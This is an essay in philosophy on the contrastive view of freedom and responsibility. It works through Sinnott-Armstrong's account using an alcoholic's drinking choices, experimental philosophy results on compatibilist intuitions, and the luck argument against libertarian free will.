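- An agent has freedom from constraint when no coercion, compulsion, ignorance or other constraint prevents her from doing what she wants. Determinism allows this, because her desires and values can control what she does even if earlier events fixed them.

The 2012 chapter has a longer list of barriers. According to Baumann's (2013) review of the book that contains it, *Contrastivism in Philosophy*, they are causation, external constraint, internal compulsion, ignorance, coercion, prohibition and excuse. An act can be free of some of these and not others. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an act may be free rather than the result of a shove or an addiction, but not free rather than caused by the initial conditions of the universe.

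The lecture's definition of freedom from constraint needs repair because it mentions only barriers to doing the act. Compulsion prevents an alcoholic from doing anything except drinking, so the definition, taken literally, makes even the most desperate drinker free to drink. The obvious fix is to require that no constraint prevents the agent from doing the alternative either, but then we have to say which alternative. A complete claim therefore specifies both the barriers and the alternative, in the form "as far as these barriers go, the agent was free to do A rather than B".

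Baumann wonders whether the different barriers show that "free" is ambiguous rather than contrastive. Snedegar's test for "reason" can be tried here too. "The table and the rolls are free" sounds like a joke, which suggests that "free" means different things for reservations and prices, and that the restaurant is a poor model for Sinnott-Armstrong's purpose. But when the word is applied to acts, as in "Neither the prisoner nor the hostage was free to leave", it can cover both a locked door and a threat without sounding like a pun.

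A different problem is that the members of a contrast class must exclude one another, and the barriers do not. A bank clerk can be both threatened and misinformed, and whatever results from an addiction also results from prior causes. A contrastivist can pair each barrier with its absence, giving sets such as {compelled, not compelled} and {caused, not caused}. But "free from" then works much like "safe from". That phrase also needs a list of dangers, yet nobody would normally explain it with "rather than". The stronger case for contrastivism comes from what agents are free to do.

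### Four verdicts on Al

Sinnott-Armstrong's main example is Al, an alcoholic who drinks some whisky at eight o'clock on Tuesday evening. According to the encyclopedia, all four of these verdicts may be true, depending on the details:

1. Al was free to drink whisky rather than wine.
2. He was free to drink it at eight rather than at nine.
3. He was not free to drink whisky rather than something non-alcoholic.
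4. He was not free to drink on Tuesday rather than wait until Wednesday.

To see what these verdicts imply for blame, we need to add someone who might complain. Suppose the whisky belonged to Al's flatmate and a bottle of Al's own wine stood next to it. Then the first verdict leaves Al open to blame for taking his flatmate's whisky rather than opening his own wine. If both bottles were his, he would be just as free, but there would be nothing to blame him for, because being free removes an excuse but doesn't show that he did anything wrong.

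Suppose that Al had to drive his daughter home at half past eight. According to the second verdict, he could have resisted drinking until nine, so she can blame him for drinking before the drive rather than after it. This may be the most serious complaint anyone has about the evening, even though it concerns only a single hour.

Given the third verdict, if Al had promised his sister to stay sober, she cannot fairly blame him for having whisky rather than lemonade, at least based on what he could do at eight o'clock. She might still blame him for something earlier, such as cancelling a place at a clinic. Similarly, given the fourth verdict, if Al had a job interview on Wednesday morning, he has an excuse for drinking the night before it rather than the night after.

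The daughter and the sister are complaining about the same glass of whisky, but only one of them is right. If we asked only whether Al drank freely, we would have to accept both complaints or reject both.

Splitting the act into facts does not separate the verdicts in this example. A non-contrastivist might say that Al is responsible for what he drank and when he drank it, but not for the fact that he drank. But the first and third verdicts both concern what was in the glass, and the second and fourth both concern the time. Even for the single fact that Al drank at eight on Tuesday, the verdict depends on the comparison, since he was free to drink then rather than at nine o'clock but not rather than on Wednesday.

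A better reply appeals to abilities. Al was able to wait an hour but not a day. Each of these claims relates a person to an act, without adding an alternative as a third term. Perhaps "free to do A rather than B" just means "able to do A and able to do B". This reading would be the counterpart of Snedegar's shallow contrastivism about reasons, and nothing in Al's case counts against it. Sinnott-Armstrong would still have most of what he wants, because the question "was Al's drinking free?" would not specify which abilities to check.

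Baumann's objection that much of this freedom is trivial is harder to answer. In his example, a prisoner can choose which wall of his cell to bang his head against but cannot choose to leave. Baumann asks whether contrastivism can explain why some freedoms are worth so much more than others. It can't by itself, but it can draw on the theory of reasons. The prisoner has no reason to prefer either wall, while Al has an excellent reason to prefer nine o'clock to eight. For purposes of blame, being free to do A rather than B matters only when there was a reason to do one rather than the other.

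### What research on addiction supports

Writers on addiction often treat it either as a brain disease that leaves no role for willpower or as a matter of ordinary choice. *Addiction between compulsion and choice* (Holton and Berridge 2014) quotes a popular book that calls it a myth that "addiction is a willpower problem", on the ground that addiction occurs in a dopamine system outside conscious control. If that is right, we should expect Al to lack freedom on the third and fourth comparisons, and the first two need some explaining. If addiction is ordinary choice, he was free on all four.

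The philosopher Holton and the neuroscientist Berridge defend a middle position. In *Addiction and Self-Control*, a review of the collection in which their paper appeared, Perring reports that they see addiction as a malfunction of the system that produces wanting, but think addicts still have some control over which desires they act on. This differs slightly from Sinnott-Armstrong's middle position, because that control might include some control over whether to drink at all.

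The evidence most clearly supports the first two verdicts. Henden's *Addiction as a Disorder of Self-Control* starts from the claim that many addicts act intentionally, often deliberately, and appear to respond to many ordinary incentives and disincentives. Someone who can plan a trip to the shop and hide the bottle afterwards can presumably choose whisky over wine, or put off a drink until visitors have gone.

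The same evidence casts doubt on the third verdict. If Al would have taken the lemonade with his boss in the room, it is not obvious that he was unable to take it when he was alone. Henden nonetheless thinks that impaired self-control should remain a defining feature of addiction, and that the task is to explain what self-control is.

Levy's *How Addicts Lose Control* offers an answer that fits the fourth verdict well. It starts from the puzzle that nearly everything addicts do to get and use drugs is instrumentally rational, and so seems to be under control. Levy concludes that addicts control their behaviour but lose control of the mental states behind it, which shift when they meet a cue. At noon, Al may think it best to wait until Wednesday. At eight he sees the bottle, now thinks it best to drink, and so drinks. He lacks the power to make his noon judgement last until evening. Levy calls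 this an impairment of diachronic agency, meaning agency extended over time, and he thinks moral responsibility requires such agency.

This helps explain why Al might be unable to wait a day, but not why he could wait an hour, since a cue can overturn a plan in seconds. It is also odd to hold both the second and fourth verdicts. If Al can always wait another hour, he can wait from eight until nine, from nine until ten, and so on, and after twenty-four hours he will have waited a full day, until eight o'clock on Wednesday.

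The puzzle goes away if control comes in degrees. Suppose that each time Al tries to hold out for another hour, he has, say, a 90% chance of succeeding. His chance of holding out for twenty-four hours in a row is then 0.9 to the power of 24, or about 8%. On this view, "free" and "not free" are labels for the two ends of a scale, and there is no particular hour at which Al goes from one to the other.

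According to Perring, Sinnott-Armstrong himself argues in the 2013 collection that responsibility comes in degrees, and that we should ask to what extent addicts are responsible instead of whether they are. He says little there about how to measure this in a particular case. Hanna Pickard, a philosopher and therapist, and Steve Pearce, a psychiatrist, also conclude that control comes in degrees, based on clinical work with addicts who also have personality disorders.

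Even if control comes in degrees, contrasts are still needed. Burdman's *A Pluralistic Account of Degrees of Control in Addiction* treats degrees of control as degrees of responsiveness to reasons to do otherwise, so we have to specify what doing otherwise would be. Suppose that Al would switch to wine for £1, wait until nine for £5, and switch to lemonade only for £200. If we say that he has "some control over his drinking", we leave out the difference between the wine and the lemonade. But if we say flatly that he was not free to choose lemonade, we miss how he differs from another alcoholic who would choose it for £20.

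The price someone would accept to give up a drink is only a rough guide to whether they can control their drinking. A whisky collector might turn down £200 to give up a glass from a rare bottle without having any trouble with control. We would also need to know whether the drinker wanted to refuse the drink, tried to, and failed.

So the research fits the view that Al has more control over some comparisons than others. It gives less support to four yes-or-no verdicts, and none of it tests Al's comparisons directly. The third verdict is the least secure, yet it is the one most people have in mind when they excuse addicts. *Conceptualizations of Addiction and Moral Responsibility* reports that lay people seem to associate addiction with a loss of free will. Sinnott-Armstrong helpfully counters this in his chapter, where he insists that "addicts never have no control at all in any circumstances".

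The relevant comparison may also concern choices made years before the Tuesday in question. *Addiction, Responsibility, and a Sorites Problem* discusses a father who has one drink, then another, until alcoholism leads him to severely harm his wife and children. He decided each time whether to have a beer or go to the bar, but he probably never decided to drink for years. He may have been free each evening to drink rather than not, without ever facing a choice between years of heavy drinking and years of moderation. Someone who excuses Al on Tuesday but blames him for having become an alcoholic has changed the comparison, and needs a new account of what he was free to do and could have foreseen.

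Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly think this attention to control is misplaced. As Perring describes their view, addicts deserve blame if they act from ill will, or from a lack of concern for people to whom they have a duty, whether or not they act autonomously. Schroeder and Arpaly apply this to David Carr, who neglected his young daughters to get and take drugs, and conclude that he was no less loving than other parents, because his cravings did not reflect his values. On their approach, Al's daughter should ask what his drinking before the drive showed about how much he cared for her. His ability to wait until nine would still be evidence about that, since a craving he could easily have put off is hard to call irresistible.

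### Does the free will dispute go away?

According to Sinnott-Armstrong's lecture, compatibilists and incompatibilists have each found a legitimate concept of freedom and wrongly declared it to be the only one. Determinism rules out freedom from causation, as incompatibilists claim, but it allows freedom from constraint, as compatibilists claim. He says that once each side accepts the other's concept as legitimate, they have nothing left to disagree about.

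The 2012 chapter also contains a diagnosis of the arguments. Baumann reports Sinnott-Armstrong as holding that classic arguments for the incompatibility of determinism and responsibility equivocate between contrast sets. Here is a simple argument of that sort:

1. Nobody is responsible for an act unless it was free.
2. If determinism is true, no act is free.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody is responsible for anything.

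The first premise is very plausible if "free" means free from constraint, and the second is true if it means free from causation. Someone who accepts both by switching meanings has made a mistake. But an incompatibilist can mean freedom from causation in both places. The argument is then valid, and the two sides disagree about its first premise.

Baumann also doubts that van Inwagen's Consequence Argument involves any such switch, and he seems to be right. Its premises are that the past and the laws are not up to us, and its conclusion is that their consequences are not up to us either. Suppose "up to us" means that things would have gone differently if we had wanted them to. The remote past and the laws would not have been different if Al had wanted lemonade, but his choice of drink might have been, so the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If "up to us" instead means free from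 all prior causes, the conclusion follows. A contrastivist can therefore reject the argument for the first kind of freedom and accept it for the second, without accusing van Inwagen of equivocating.

Sources differ on which kind of freedom Sinnott-Armstrong thinks blame requires. According to the encyclopedia, he denies in the 2012 chapter that any one kind of constraint is the relevant one, so he takes no side on whether anyone is ever responsible. In the lecture, however, he takes a side. He says that freedom from causation matters to metaphysicians who ask how humans fit into the universe, but that for ethicists who ask whether wrongdoers deserve blame or punishment, "what matters is freedom from constraint". The title of his *Moral Responsibility without (Some Kinds of) Freedom* (2022) fits the lecture, since it suggests that responsibility requires some kinds of freedom but not others.

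The lecture's position is therefore neutral about what freedom is and compatibilist about responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with the relevance scepticism he defends elsewhere, which would have him suspend judgement about whether constraints are the relevant barriers. Perhaps he means only that people check for constraints when they decide whom to blame. That would be consistent with his scepticism, but it describes the practice of blaming without showing that anyone deserves blame.

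Sceptics about responsibility deny that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* reports that most of them think our acts and characters ultimately result from factors beyond our control, whether determinism, chance or luck. They conclude that nobody is ever responsible in the sense that would justify resentment, indignation or other responses based on desert. They can still support sanctions that deter, rehabilitate or incapacitate offenders. Such a sceptic can accept the lecture's whole account of freedom from constraint, and treat it as a good way to identify the people sanctions will influence.

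The lecture gives two reasons for its answer. The first is that we do not deserve blame when we are ignorant or when someone coerces us. This shows that blame requires freedom from constraint, but not that it requires nothing else. The second is that if responsibility required freedom from causation, we could never tell who was responsible, because we can never tell who has that freedom. Many sceptics would accept this and conclude that we should stop blaming people. Responsibility may still depend on a condition we cannot check, and when the result is punishment, our inability to check seems a reason for caution.

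Derk Pereboom's four-case argument also challenges the compatibilist answer. In each case, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists manipulate his brain so that he reasons his way to the murder, and in the second, they programmed him early in life. In the third, a strict upbringing produced his character, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic universe. In every case he does what he wants, for his own reasons, and meets the conditions that compatibilists usually give for moral responsibility. Pereboom asks which difference between the cases would make Plum deserve blame in the last if he does not deserve it in the first.

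A contrastivist can put manipulation on the list of constraints. But they then need a principle that counts the influence of neuroscientists as a constraint but not the influence of parents, and the idea that freedom is relative to a list does not supply one. They can borrow a principle that compatibilists have proposed, but the answer to Pereboom would then come from compatibilism.

Some sceptics would not be satisfied even with freedom from causation. Galen Strawson argues that to be truly responsible, we would have to have made ourselves the way we are, which is impossible whether or not determinism is true. The lecture's choice between two freedoms leaves out this view. It also doesn't account for a common feeling described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), that when we blame ourselves for something, we could have chosen and done otherwise.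 A compatibilist will say that this means "could have, had I wanted to", and an incompatibilist will say that it means more, so they still have the same disagreement even when they stop arguing about the word "free".

### Abstract questions and a murder

Even if contrastivism does not settle the dispute, it might explain why people find both sides convincing. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*. They asked students at the University of Utah to imagine two universes. In Universe A, past events completely cause everything that happens, including people's decisions. For example, given what came before, John had to decide to have French fries. Universe B is the same except that past events do not completely cause human decisions. Over 90% of the students thought our universe was more like B.

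Nichols and Knobe then assigned the students at random to different questions. Some read about Bill, who lives in Universe A, wants to be with his secretary, and thinks he must kill his wife and three children to do so. He sets up a device that burns down the house while he is away on business. When asked whether Bill is fully morally responsible for killing them, 72% of these students answered yes, the compatibilist answer. Others were asked only an abstract question, whether anyone in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for what they do, and 86% answered no.

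The students may have lost track of determinism in a long story, so Nichols and Knobe also tried a one-sentence version in which Bill stabs his family to death. The share of compatibilist answers fell to 50%, still far above the figure of about 14% for the abstract question.

Nichols and Knobe suspected that emotion was the cause. They hypothesized that most people hold an incompatibilist theory, but that a horrible crime provokes a reaction that overrides it. Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono (2024), in *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?*, describe a second experiment that tested this by varying both the crime and the universe. The figures are the shares of participants who held the agent fully responsible.

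| | Decisions determined | Decisions not determined |
|---|---|---|
| Mark cheats on his taxes | 23% | 89% |
| Bill sexually assaults a stranger | 64% | 95% |

Determinism made a large difference to judgements of the tax cheat and a smaller one to judgements of the rapist, as the hypothesis predicts. Later work supports the hypothesis less well. Inarimori and colleagues report that patients with a form of dementia that dulls emotional reactions also gave compatibilist answers about concrete cases. They add that a meta-analysis of 30 studies, 19 of them unpublished, found only a small effect of emotion.

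The difference between answers to abstract and concrete questions has held up much better. In a study that used Nichols and Knobe's abstract question, majorities gave the incompatibilist answer in the United States (75%), India (72%), Colombia (68%) and Hong Kong (63%). In another study, which used a case almost identical to Bill's in 20 countries, people generally gave compatibilist answers about blame and punishment.

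### Different barriers or different explanations?

The contrastive explanation is that the two questions make students think of different barriers. A student who reads about the beginning of the universe and then hears a general question thinks about prior causes. A student who reads about Bill looks for the usual excuses and finds none, since nobody threatened Bill, he knew what the fire would do, and he had no irresistible urge. Both students can be right because they are answering different questions.

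Sinnott-Armstrong helped test this idea in *Freedom From What?* (Simmons, Rehren and colleagues 2022). The team predicted that people who deny that an agent in a deterministic scenario is free are thinking about freedom from determination, and that people who say the agent is free are thinking about freedom from constraint. Their first study supported the prediction about people who deny freedom. When these participants later considered modified scenarios without determinism, they seemed to be thinking about constraints.

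Their second study tested a rival idea, the bypassing hypothesis, on which people deny freedom because they mistakenly think determinism means that our desires and decisions make no difference to what we do. But participants who thought determinism excluded freedom generally did not deny that desires and decisions cause acts, and their answers about causation did little to explain their answers about freedom.

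This is good evidence that people use "free" in more than one way. It is harder to apply to Nichols and Knobe's results, because they asked about responsibility in Universe A without using the word "free". If 86% of people deny responsibility when they think about prior causes, then either they take responsibility to require freedom from causation, as incompatibilists do, or their use of "responsible" shifts along with their use of "free". A contrastivist can choose the second explanation, but it undercuts the lecture's claim that only constraints matter for blame.

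Simmons and colleagues found that many participants ascribed responsibility without freedom, and that the vast majority distinguished causes that constrain from causes that do not. *Responsibility Without Freedom?* (Vierkant, Deutschländer and colleagues, 2019), another study co-authored by Sinnott-Armstrong, starts from similar findings that lay people may not treat freedom as a condition of responsibility, contrary to what many philosophers assume.

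In *The Explanatory Component of Moral Responsibility* (2012) and *A Unified Empirical Account of Responsibility Judgments* (2013), Gunnar Björnsson and Karl Persson propose that to hold someone responsible for an event is to take some relevant part of the person's motivation to be a significant part of the explanation of that event. What people count as significant depends on their interests and on what they take for granted. For example, an investigator explains a house fire by citing the faulty wiring, not the oxygen, though the fire needed both.

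On this account, the description of Universe A invites the students to explain everything by earlier events, back to the beginning of the universe. A person's motives then seem to explain little, because they are only one in a long series of causes, and the person no longer seems responsible. But in the story about Bill, the obvious explanation of the fire is his desire to be with his secretary, so the students pay less attention to the early history of the universe.

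Björnsson and Persson's account does not require people to misunderstand determinism, so the results about bypassing fit it as well as they fit Sinnott-Armstrong's. Someone can know that Bill's desire caused the fire and still not find the desire a very significant explanation when thinking about the whole history of the universe.

The tax evasion case separates the two accounts more clearly. Mark faced no more coercion, compulsion or ignorance than Bill did, and both lived in the same kind of universe. A shift between barriers therefore does not obviously explain why 64% held Bill responsible and only 23% held Mark responsible. Björnsson and Persson can say that a violent assault makes us look for something in the attacker that explains it, while a little tax evasion hardly seems to need explaining. That is plausible, but an account that lets significance depend on people's interests can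 easily be adjusted to fit results after the fact.

A cleaner test would state the barriers explicitly. Researchers could ask one group whether people in Universe A can be responsible "when nobody forces them, they know what they are doing and they are not acting from a compulsion", and ask another group the same question about Bill. If a shift between barriers explains the original results, the two groups should now largely agree. If they still differ, and the difference varies with how well people think the agent's motives explain the act, that would favour Björnsson and Persson.

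The accounts also differ on whether anyone has made a mistake. For a contrastivist, the student who denies responsibility in Universe A and the student who blames Bill may both be right. Björnsson and Persson use their account to defend responsibility against the sceptic. If the sceptic's argument convinces us by making motives look insignificant, and they look insignificant only from an unusually distant point of view, then the argument has not shown that our everyday judgements are false. The sceptic can reply that the distant view is more accurate because it leaves less out, so Björnsson and Persson need a reason to prefer the everyday view when judging blame.

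Explanations are often contrastive, as van Fraassen held. If the question is why Bill set the fire that killed his family rather than asking for a divorce, the beginning of the universe does not explain it. The universe began in the same way for every unhappy husband in Universe A, and most of them presumably did not kill anyone. What Bill wanted, and what he was willing to do to get it, explains his choice much better.

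## Asking whether the choice must be explained as this rather than that

Bill's desire to be with his secretary explains why he set the fire rather than asking for a divorce. A choice is harder to explain when the agent has strong reasons on both sides. Kane (2021), in *Making Sense of a Free Will that is Incompatible with Determinism*, borrows van Inwagen's example of John, who is deciding whether to steal from a church poor box. John desperately needs the money and knows the church is usually empty on weekday afternoons. He also has serious moral qualms, because the money goes to people who may need it more. If he steals the money, his need seems to explain why. But he would have needed it just as much if he had left it there, so it is less clear that his need explains why he stole it rather than leaving it.

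Robert Kane is a libertarian about free will, an incompatibilist who thinks we sometimes choose freely. Libertarians therefore believe that some choices are undetermined, meaning that the past and the laws of nature leave more than one outcome open until the agent chooses. For Kane, choices like John's are the clearest examples. Critics reply that if John's choice was undetermined, it was just luck.

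### The luck argument

Applied to John, the argument runs as follows:

1. If John's choice was undetermined, nothing about him or his situation beforehand explains why he chose to steal the money rather than leave it.
2. If nothing explains this, the difference between his stealing the money and his leaving it is a matter of luck.
3. If that difference is a matter of luck, John is not responsible for choosing to steal.
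4. So if John's choice was undetermined, he is not responsible for it.

Harrison (2005), in *Free will and luck*, presents the worry by imagining that God rewinds the clock a hundred times to just before John makes a choice and lets events run again. John's character, thoughts and reasons are the same each time, but he steals the money in seventy replays and leaves it in thirty. Whether he became a thief may then seem to depend on which replay we live in.

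Alfred Mele wrote some of the best-known versions of the argument but does not accept its conclusion. Elzein reports in *The demand for contrastive explanations* (2018) that Mele compares himself to a theist who studies the problem of evil in the hope of encouraging better answers to it. Michael Almeida and Mark Bernstein accept the conclusion. They argue that controlling what you do includes having the power not to do the alternative. An explanation of John's theft that is equally compatible with his leaving the money gives no information about that power.

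Premises 2 and 3 are about the contrast of stealing rather than leaving the money, while the conclusion is about the choice to steal. The step from the contrast to the choice deserves more attention from contrastivists than it usually gets, especially since Julia Driver has argued that luck is itself contrastive.

### Explaining this and explaining this rather than that

In a story that philosophers of explanation often tell, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton answers, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robs banks rather than shoe shops, but not why he robs banks rather than earning an honest living, which is what the priest wanted to know.

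A contrastive explanation has to account for the difference between what happened and a particular alternative. According to Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P and the absence of any corresponding event in the history of not-Q. Almeida and Bernstein apply this condition to a choice between jobs. If only one university offers you a post, the offer explains why you went there rather than to another university. But if you had equally attractive offers from both, neither offer explains why you went to one rather than the other. John is like someone with two offers, since he has a motive for each choice.

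Normative reasons are different from explanations. On Snedegar's definition, John's need can be a reason to steal the money rather than leave it, since stealing relieves that need better. The needs of the poor are a reason to leave the money rather than steal it. Both claims are true whatever John does, so neither explains why he did one thing rather than the other.

### Whether chance rules out contrastive explanation

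David Lewis thought that we can explain why a chance event occurred, but not why it occurred rather than an alternative that was also possible. In *The Explanation of Chance Events*, Percival (1999) describes how Lewis used this distinction to reconcile our habit of explaining everyday events with the indeterminism suggested by quantum mechanics. In *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, Hitchcock (1999) calls this sort of position "an untenable compromise". He argues that if we can explain undetermined events at all, we can also explain them contrastively.

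Suppose that John's qualms alone would leave him with a 5% chance of stealing the money, and that his need raises it to 70%. If he steals the money, his need can explain why he stole it rather than leaving it. Suppose also that without his qualms he would have had only a 1% chance of leaving the money, and that they raise it to 30%. If he leaves it, his qualms can explain why he left it rather than stealing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes a reply to the luck argument along these lines, in which whichever choice the agent makes has a contrastive explanation in the reasons that raised its probability and helped to cause it.

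The reply conflicts with Lipton's condition, because John's qualms could have caused him to leave the money just as his need caused him to steal it. Hitchcock answers that how good an explanation is depends partly on what the listener already knows. A parishioner who knows John only as a decent man learns something when she hears about his debts, but she would learn nothing if she already knew about the debts, the qualms and the 70% chance. As Elzein points out, people who deny that undetermined choices have contrastive explanations must either ignore this practical side of explanation or assume a listener who already knows everything about the agent.

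So premise 1 is false for most listeners but more plausible for a listener who knows everything. John's need explains why he steals in seventy replays rather than five, but nothing explains why the actual case was one of the seventy. The luck argument works only if John's control over his choice depends on there being such an explanation.

Pruss (2011), in *Contrastive explanations of free choices*, tries to give an explanation that would satisfy even the well-informed listener. He suggests that a fact is enough if it explains why the agent did A and not B and could not have explained B, where A and B are incompatible. We can then explain John's choice by saying that his reasons favoured stealing with at least a certain strength and leaving the money with at most a certain strength. This could not explain his leaving the money, because it doesn't imply that he had any reason to leave it.

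But a matching statement is also true of John, with a minimum strength for the reasons to leave the money and a maximum for the reasons to steal it. Both statements are true in all hundred replays. Under Pruss's conditions, we can pick whichever statement fits the outcome, but this does little to explain why the outcomes differ.

Randolph Clarke, who defended contrastive explanations of free choices in a 1996 paper, has also developed a theory on which free decisions have two sorts of cause. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, John's recognising his need would cause his decision without determining it, and John himself would also cause it, in a way that doesn't consist of events in his mind causing other events. The theory keeps the ordinary explanation in terms of reasons and adds that John, rather than chance, settled the matter. Yet if we replay the scene a hundred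 times, John causes a theft in seventy replays and causes himself to leave the money in thirty. Clarke's theory may explain who is in control, but it doesn't explain why John steals in some replays rather than leaving the money, as he does in others.

### Kane's agent who wants both

Kane does not think John needs to be able to answer it. Responsible people must sometimes perform what he calls self-forming actions, undetermined choices in which someone torn between two courses helps decide what sort of person to be.

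In earlier work, Kane said that a torn agent makes two efforts at once. *Self-Forming Actions, Snap Decisions, and Indeterminism* (Campbell 2017) describes Kane's favourite example, in which a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting could stop to help the victim of an assault. She tries both to choose the meeting and to choose to help. Each effort makes the other harder, and this conflict makes the outcome undetermined. But whichever effort succeeds, she has done something she was trying to do, for reasons she endorses. Kane compares this to a man who hits a glass table to break it. He may well be responsible if the table breaks, even if it was undetermined whether it would.

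Critics asked how it could be rational to try to make two incompatible choices at once. They also pointed out that the man is responsible for breaking the table because he was free to hit it or not, so Kane still had to explain what made the businesswoman's efforts free.

Kane has since dropped the claim that the efforts happen at the same time. On his newer account, John's thoughts at some point incline him towards stealing, and he makes an effort to choose it. If his qualms make the effort fail, he has made no choice yet, rather than a choice to leave the money. He may go on deliberating until he makes another effort, perhaps to choose to leave it. Kane therefore rejects his critics' assumption that the same deliberation could have led straight to either choice.

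This changes the contrast class at the moment of choice from {choose to steal, choose to leave the money} to {choose to steal, make no choice yet}. Kane is entitled to the change, but it doesn't remove the problem. Imagine two Johns with the same past up to two o'clock, when each makes the same effort to choose theft. One succeeds. The other fails, thinks for ten more minutes about who the money is for, and goes home. Nothing before two o'clock explains why only one of them chose to steal.

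Kane also replies that his critics expect too much of a contrastive explanation, often assuming that it must show the other choice would have been unreasonable. Nobody can explain a self-forming action that way, because the agent must be able to choose either option rationally. The agent's reasons are "good enough" to make the choice reasonable without making the alternative unreasonable. Kane compares such a person to a novelist who has to decide how a heroine will act in a crisis when nothing already written settles it. He accepts that this leaves something arbitrary about the choice, but thinks that people cannot help to form their own characters without it.

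Kane has also said that in making the choice, the agent comes to want to act on one set of reasons more than on the other. That can't explain the choice, since the choice produces the stronger want. One question in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare is whether this circular explanation amounts to admitting that there is no answer to why the agent chose one course rather than the other. Kane does seem to admit this in the sense that interests the well-informed listener, but he claims that John is responsible anyway.

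### Levy's dilemma

In 2005, Neil Levy argued that this claim leaves libertarians with a dilemma. If responsibility requires a contrastive explanation, nobody is responsible for an undetermined choice between options like John's. If it doesn't, and we are responsible because we try to make a choice, then torn agents are responsible for too much. On Kane's earlier account, John tried to choose to leave the money as well as to steal it, so he would be responsible for leaving it even though he stole it. As Campbell summarises the objection, agents would be responsible for what they try to do and not just for what they do.

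Kane can avoid the second half of the dilemma by requiring that the effort succeed. John may deserve a little credit for struggling against temptation, but he isn't responsible for leaving the money, because he never left it. However, John makes the same efforts in every replay, and which one succeeds varies. What he must answer for therefore depends on which effort happens to succeed.

Storrs McCall and E. J. Lowe tried to avoid the problem by treating a decision as an extended process of weighing reasons. In their *Determinists Have Run Out of Luck*, Jane is deciding between a surfing holiday in Hawaii and white-water rafting in Colorado. If she gives more weight to surfing, this seems to explain why she picks Hawaii. Levy argues that her reasons cannot explain why she gave surfing more weight, because "the reasons that would explain the weighting are the weighted reasons themselves".

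McCall and Lowe reply that reasons can explain why someone chose one option rather than another without making that choice inevitable. This is plausible if Jane already cared more about surfing. But if she was evenly torn, saying that she weighed surfing more heavily seems to redescribe her decision rather than explain it.

Levy (2011) later argued in *Hard Luck* that libertarians can amend their theories so that luck threatens them no more than it threatens compatibilism, but he thinks luck is a problem for both. According to the review of *Hard Luck* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks that if determinism is true, a choice that expresses the agent's basic traits is a matter of luck because having those traits was luck. A choice that does not express them, on his view, depends too much on other factors beyond the agent's control.

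### Why determinism may not help

Nadine Elzein also argues that the luck argument is a problem for both sides, but she focuses on the demand for contrastive explanations. She grants for the sake of argument that such an explanation must cite causes sufficient for the agent's doing A and not doing B, which seems to require determinism. She then asks whether determinism would be enough.

If someone tampers with Niyah's brain and forces her to choose A, the tampering explains why she chose A rather than B, but it gives her no control over the choice. People who demand a contrastive explanation therefore want one in terms of the agent's own psychology, such as her reasons, motives or character. Elzein argues that physical determinism doesn't supply this kind of explanation. Even if physical laws fix every movement of your neurons, there may be no strict laws connecting your reasons to your choices.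 Perhaps people who want beer will order it, other things being equal, but we can't use that rule to predict what you will do if you also want to stay sober.

Elzein calls a decision non-trivial when the agent's reasons do not decisively favour one option. Choosing between two desserts can be non-trivial, while calling an ambulance for a badly injured relative is trivial, because there is nothing to agonise over. She concludes that we can rarely if ever give a deterministic explanation of a non-trivial decision in terms of relevant psychological features, even if determinism is true. By the standard that Almeida and Bernstein apply to libertarians, then, a person with two equally attractive job offers is not responsible for accepting one of them in a deterministic world either.

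A compatibilist could answer that brain activity is part of the agent, so a neural explanation should count. Elzein objects that seizures and tumours also involve activity in the agent's brain. We distinguish that activity from genuine agency by how it relates to the agent's psychology, which brings back the original requirement.

Alternatively, perhaps a physical difference is a sign of a relevant psychological difference, even if we can't identify it. Elzein compares the brain to a computer that breaks ties with a "random" number generator. The generator is usually deterministic, but its output is arbitrary in every way that matters to the user. A brain might settle hard choices the same way.

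Even an explanation that involves the agent's mind may not help. Suppose Natalia must hire one of two equally good candidates, and she picks one only because he is wearing a blue shirt and she happened to see something pleasant in that colour earlier in the day. This is a psychological explanation of why she picked him rather than the other candidate, but it is hard to see how it gives her more control than an undetermined choice would have.

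Elzein is too quick to say that a deterministic psychology would require reasons to be decisive in every case. John might be badly torn and still be moved by whichever desire is slightly stronger. If his need is stronger than his qualms, a compatibilist can say that this is why he stole the money rather than leaving it, even though either choice would have been reasonable.

But libertarians can say that the same small difference in strength made the theft more likely. To rule out their explanation, the compatibilist has to insist on causes that guarantee the choice. Physical determinism doesn't show that John's motives guarantee his choice, so Elzein's main point still stands.

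The only remaining difference between the two sides is that in a deterministic world, John steals in all hundred replays. Someone who thinks that responsibility requires the same result every time will not be persuaded by Elzein, who discusses only the versions of the luck argument that demand contrastive explanations. But if a detail of John's synapses with no bearing on his reasons determined whether he stole, getting the same result every time would only mean that the detail was the same every time.

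### What follows from what

The luck argument involves three claims that are easy to confuse: that John is responsible for stealing the money, that he is responsible for stealing it rather than leaving it, and that there is an explanation of why he stole it rather than leaving it. The table shows the inferences between such claims, where A is what the agent did and B is an alternative.

| From | To | Does it follow? |
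|---|---|---|
| Responsible for A | Responsible for A rather than B | Not for every B. John may be responsible for stealing a banknote, but not for taking a widow's last one rather than the one next to it, if he couldn't tell them apart. |
| Responsible for A rather than B | Responsible for A | No. Al may be responsible for drinking whisky rather than wine, but not for drinking whisky rather than lemonade. |
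| Responsible for A | An explanation of A rather than B | Not for every B. Perhaps nothing explains why John took one banknote rather than the other. |
| An explanation of A rather than B | Responsible for A, or for A rather than B | No. Tampering explains Niyah's choice. |
| Responsible for A rather than B | An explanation of A rather than B | Disputed. It depends on how much the explanation must do. |

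A libertarian might try to block premise 3, since being responsible for A does not always make someone responsible for A rather than B. John could then be responsible for stealing the money even if it was luck that he stole it rather than leaving it. This reply does not work well for a contrastivist, because the parish's complaint is precisely that John took the money when he could have left it. If he isn't responsible for that, his responsibility for stealing does little to address the complaint.

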